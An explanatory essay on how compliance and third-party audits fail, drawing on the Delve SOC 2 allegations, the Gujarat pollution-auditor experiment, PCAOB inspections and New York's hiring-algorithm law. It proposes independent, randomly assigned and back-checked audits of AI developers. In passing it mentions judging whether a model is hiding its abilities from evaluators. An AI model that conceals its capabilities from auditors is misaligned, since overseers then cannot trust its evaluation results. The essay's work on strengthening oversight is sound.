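In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused Delve, an American compliance start-up, of mass-producing SOC 2 reports, which are accountants' opinions on a supplier's controls. Delve sells software that collects evidence for these reports, and it introduces customers to audit firms. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and the audit firms signed them without doing real tests. Delve's customers have included AI companies such as Lovable, so a company that checks its AI suppliers' paperwork could easily have relied on one of these reports.

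### The leaked drafts and Delve's answer

In December 2025 hundreds of Delve customers received an anonymous email about a Delve spreadsheet that anyone with the link could open. The spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports. DeepDelver and some colleagues analysed 494 draft SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them and the same grammatical mistake in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and final verdict before the customer had filled in the description of its own company.

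The 259 Type 2 drafts, which should report tests carried out over several months, all had the same results. In every one, the auditor supposedly could not test the control on staff changes because no significant change had happened. If each company had a 95 percent chance of getting through the period without one, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 600,000.

DeepDelver also describes being a customer of Delve, which first asked their company for $15,000. Delve dropped the price to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test, once it realised that the company was serious about going to a competitor. The software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. DeepDelver's company accepted material it knew to be inaccurate, and kept quiet when a questionnaire tool gave false answers to a buyer. If this account is right, Delve's customers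 were best placed to notice the problem, but their own sales depended on not mentioning it.

Delve denies the accusation. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company doesn't issue reports or produce fake evidence, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It attributes the shared wording to standard lists of controls and to templates from the auditors, and says customers are supposed to edit the sample minutes. About two weeks later, Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for falling short of the company's own standard, but blamed the posts on an attacker who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen the data. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free re-audits and halted all automation that touched the auditors' work.

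Delve is right that two honest reports can list the same controls in the same words. Its explanation is less convincing for identical test results, especially about events that should differ between companies. But the leaked files were drafts, and a careful auditor could have replaced every conclusion before signing. An investigator could find out whether that happened by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and reading the auditors' working papers. How the files leaked matters much less, since Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was its own.

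### What others have established since

Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, but an investor can do that without deciding whether an accusation is true. Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action over a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting company. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor and two of its vendors, including Delve, negligently failed to protect personal information (Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*). This is also only an allegation, and it concerns the breach rather than who wrote the audit reports.

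Besides looking into allegations about one compliance vendor, the AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work what to look for in SOC 2 engagements. Its guidance doesn't mention Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that engagements fail professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client. Under the guidance, reviewers who suspect a problem should compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If they looked at only one, as they otherwise might, they couldn't tell whether the firm had reused the same work for other clients.

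The AICPA has said that this kind of report would be unacceptable, but that statement is not a finding that Delve or its auditors produced one.

Even with better guidance, peer review is slow. Enrolled firms are reviewed every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a vendor's blog post, adds that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A new firm signing ten reports a week could issue nearly 800 in that time. The firm under review also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, just as the firm's clients choose and pay the firm.

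### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors are affected when the companies they audit choose and pay them comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

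A lottery put about half the plants in the new system, and the rest carried on as before. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool, so no plant could reward or punish them. Technical staff went back to some plants without warning and measured the same pollutants again to check the auditor's readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

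Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they, or someone in their office, had picked a number that would pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly when someone else assigned and paid them than when the plant hired them, so bad character can't explain the whole problem.

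Plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, enough to move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The biggest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because they had most to fear from an honest report. The regulator tended to save its heavy penalties, including closing a plant, for the worst violations.

Duflo and her colleagues changed the assignment, the payment and the back-checks at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect.

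### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest. Under the White House accord and the Illinois law, AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may worry that no developer will hire her the next year. Volunteer auditors may also worry, because they need the developer to invite them back. METR admitted that this affected some of its wording about OpenAI's July incident.

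Back-checks would also work for some AI controls. A second team can try to reach the internet from 20 of a developer's test environments, or send a filter 1,000 fresh requests, and compare the results with the auditor's. The team needs to repeat only a small part of the work. If an auditor invented 10 of 100 results and the second team repeated 20 tests at random, the team would have about a 90 percent chance of checking at least one invented result.

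Other parts of an AI audit are harder to repeat. Two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but they could read the same safety case and honestly disagree about whether it is convincing. A back-check on that judgement can show whether the auditor read the evidence and followed her own method, but not whether she was right. Paying her according to how often the second team agreed with her would be a mistake, because she would soon learn to predict their answers.

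Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier AI models and few outsiders are qualified to examine them. Each new auditor also has to see secrets that could do harm if they leaked. Gujarat's regulator knew the pollution limits and could enforce them. If no one acts on an honest AI audit, the developer has less reason to fix the problems it found.

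### Inspecting the financial auditors

Financial auditors have had an outside inspector since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its staff check some of a firm's audits each year. If the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, they report a serious deficiency in Part I.A of the inspection report.

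These deficiencies are common, and their rates have changed a lot. At the Big Four accounting firms, the rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, 2025). It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025 (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). Inspectors also found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected that year, down from more than 75 percent (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

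The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that a deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. It adds that inspectors concentrate on selected engagements and areas of risk, so their findings may not represent all of a firm's work. The Center speaks for the audit industry, but both points are correct. But a client who pays for an opinion is entitled to expect enough evidence behind it, and in 2023 inspectors found that 46 percent of the audits they examined across all firms fell short.

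It's hard to tell how much of the recent improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at one in 14,000. The firms may have got better, or the PCAOB may have inspected differently or become more lenient. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection programme. The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions, 37 in 2025 against 51 in the comparison year, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the 2025 cases date from before the chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure in July of that year.

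An inspector of AI auditors could avoid some of this confusion by having its staff re-examine a few old audit files each year, using the new year's methods and without knowing the earlier result. If they found far fewer faults in the same files, the drop would reflect a change in the inspections rather than in the auditors' work.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI itself. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/50, or 0.6.

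Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer may therefore not need an audit if its managers say they always make up their own minds.

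Few employers seem to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored it from one that uses no tool the law covers. Some lawyers may even have advised clients not to publish, since a poor ratio could help someone sue.

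The auditors had trouble too. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around the new system. They concluded that the law did not clearly define important matters, including which tools it covered and what made an auditor independent. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves, and auditors often struggled to get the data they needed.

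New York City did little to find violations of Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city department in charge relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so few would complain. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, it misdirected 75 percent of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

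The second review of the 32 companies was a kind of back-check on the enforcing department. Without that review, it could have presented one violation among the 32 as good news.

### Causes and remedies

These cases suggest five causes of failure, each of which needs its own remedy.

| Cause | Where it appears | Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company chooses and pays | Gujarat's old system; most AI audits | An outside body assigns auditors and pays them from a pool | There are few qualified auditors to choose from |
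| Narrow scope | New York employers decide whether their tools are covered | The auditor sees the full inventory before agreeing the scope, and reports what she could not examine | The audit costs more and exposes more secrets |
| Vague criteria | New York's definitions of a covered tool and an independent auditor | Claims with a threshold, a period and a definition of failure | Companies may choose claims that are easy to meet |
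| Weak evidence | Ready-made minutes, in the allegations against Delve | The auditor collects the evidence and repeats some controls herself | She needs deeper access and more time |
| Nobody checks the auditor | A new accounting firm's first 18 months | Accreditation, surprise back-checks and an inspecting body | The inspector can be weak or slow as well |

Changing who pays would probably help most, and the six companies that signed the accord could try it without waiting for a law. Each could pay $3 million a year into a fund run by an outside body. The body would keep a list of qualified teams, remove any with ties to the company being audited, and draw one from the rest. It would spend a tenth of the fund, $1.8 million, on second teams to repeat some of the tests unannounced. The company could object to an auditor only because of a conflict of interest or a security problem, and the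 fund would pay the auditor regardless of the findings. Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors, but developers could agree to hire whichever team the body draws.

Drawing auditors by lot every year would expose developers' secrets to too many people, and each new team would spend its first months learning how the developer works. Three-year terms seem a reasonable compromise, and the developer still wouldn't decide whether its auditor got another term.

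Disclosure is easier but weaker. Auditors should publish what they receive from a developer, including free computing credits, shares and consulting fees, along with any part they played in designing the controls. Readers can then discount the report, although they may not know by how much. Some conflicts are too serious for disclosure to fix. An auditor who owns shares in the developer should sell them or leave the job to someone else.

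The prospect of a job with the audited company also creates a conflict of interest. US law makes members of a financial audit team wait a year before they can take a top finance job at the client. AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and developers generally pay far more. A one-year wait for moves in both directions would stop people from auditing safeguards they had recently helped to build, or softening a report in the hope of a job offer. It would also leave fewer people to hire, so the rule should apply only to the company being audited, not the whole industry.

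Accreditation shows that an audit firm has met some standard for competence and impartiality. Delve described the firms in its network as independent and accredited, then removed some for not meeting its standards. A buyer who checked only for accreditation would have learned very little. Accreditors need to review finished audits, repeat some of the tests, and be willing to withdraw approval from firms that fail.

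Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four levels of AI assurance, also want a body to inspect AI auditors' work. The PCAOB is a useful model for funding it, because the PCAOB's money comes mainly from a levy on public companies, and audit firms can't threaten to take their business elsewhere. The body should publish its findings about each auditor by name. The rules for auditors are still changing even in accounting, where the AICPA is reconsidering its independence rules because of private equity and new technology (Cohn (2026), *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*).

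An annual inspection can miss misconduct that a junior auditor sees, such as a partner deleting a finding after a call from the client. California protects large developers' safety staff when they report violations, but those protections were designed for developers' employees. Any new scheme should also cover auditors, contractors and testing firms, and let them report directly to the inspector. DeepDelver posted anonymously and asked reporters to write to a private email address, which makes the evidence harder to test. A safe official channel would let an investigator ask questions and see the original evidence.

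### Who counts as independent under the accord?

The White House accord settles almost none of this. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. Assessors should also be free to report unfavourable findings and stand by them when the developer disputes them or tries to narrow the audit's scope.

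Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. It has also certified Anthropic, one of the companies now looking for an auditor. Her criticism is still correct, as the one-page accord shows. Her commercial interest matters more when judging the four remedies. None of them would change who chooses and pays the auditor, which is the part of the system that Schellman earns its income from and that the Gujarat experiment changed.

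### Cost, scarce experts and false reassurance

Stricter audits cost more, and Desai worries that small developers might not be able to afford them. That worry is reasonable for a start-up with ten employees, but much less so for a developer that Illinois counts as large, since even a $600,000 audit would cost no more than 0.12 percent of its revenue. Desai proposes matching the requirements to the risk. A small supplier could pay for one honest test of its product and say clearly that nobody has examined the rest, which would be more useful to the retailer than a cheap report that claims to cover everything.

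Most people who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities already work for developers. Strict independence rules could leave nobody to do the audits, or push the work to people who don't understand it. But much of an audit doesn't require this expertise. An ordinary security engineer can check whether a test machine reaches the internet, and an accountant can find launches that went ahead without approval. The scarce experts can then spend their time on the model. They could work on loan to the inspecting body, which would pay them and not assign them to audit their former employers. Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat did, doesn't require a long list of them. Even if only three teams are qualified, a random draw prevents the developer from choosing the most lenient.

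A bad audit can also be worse than none, because a buyer who sees a clean report may skip tests she would otherwise have run. DeepDelver says that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report and just ticked a box. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers suspect that the alleged practices are not the norm but acknowledge that nobody can tell how widespread they are. They advise buyers to ask whether the findings make sense. Reports of no incidents at dozens of companies should make a buyer curious.

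Such advice helps with careless reports, but a buyer who sees only one report can't tell that hundreds of others have the same conclusions. The accountants' new reviews are better suited to finding this because the reviewer can compare five reports. Buyers could also compare reports by sharing what they are allowed to share, or ask an inspector to do it for them. They should also keep running a few tests of their own. If a filter misses 18 of the retailer's 1,000 requests, the retailer should take those misses seriously even if the audit report is clean.
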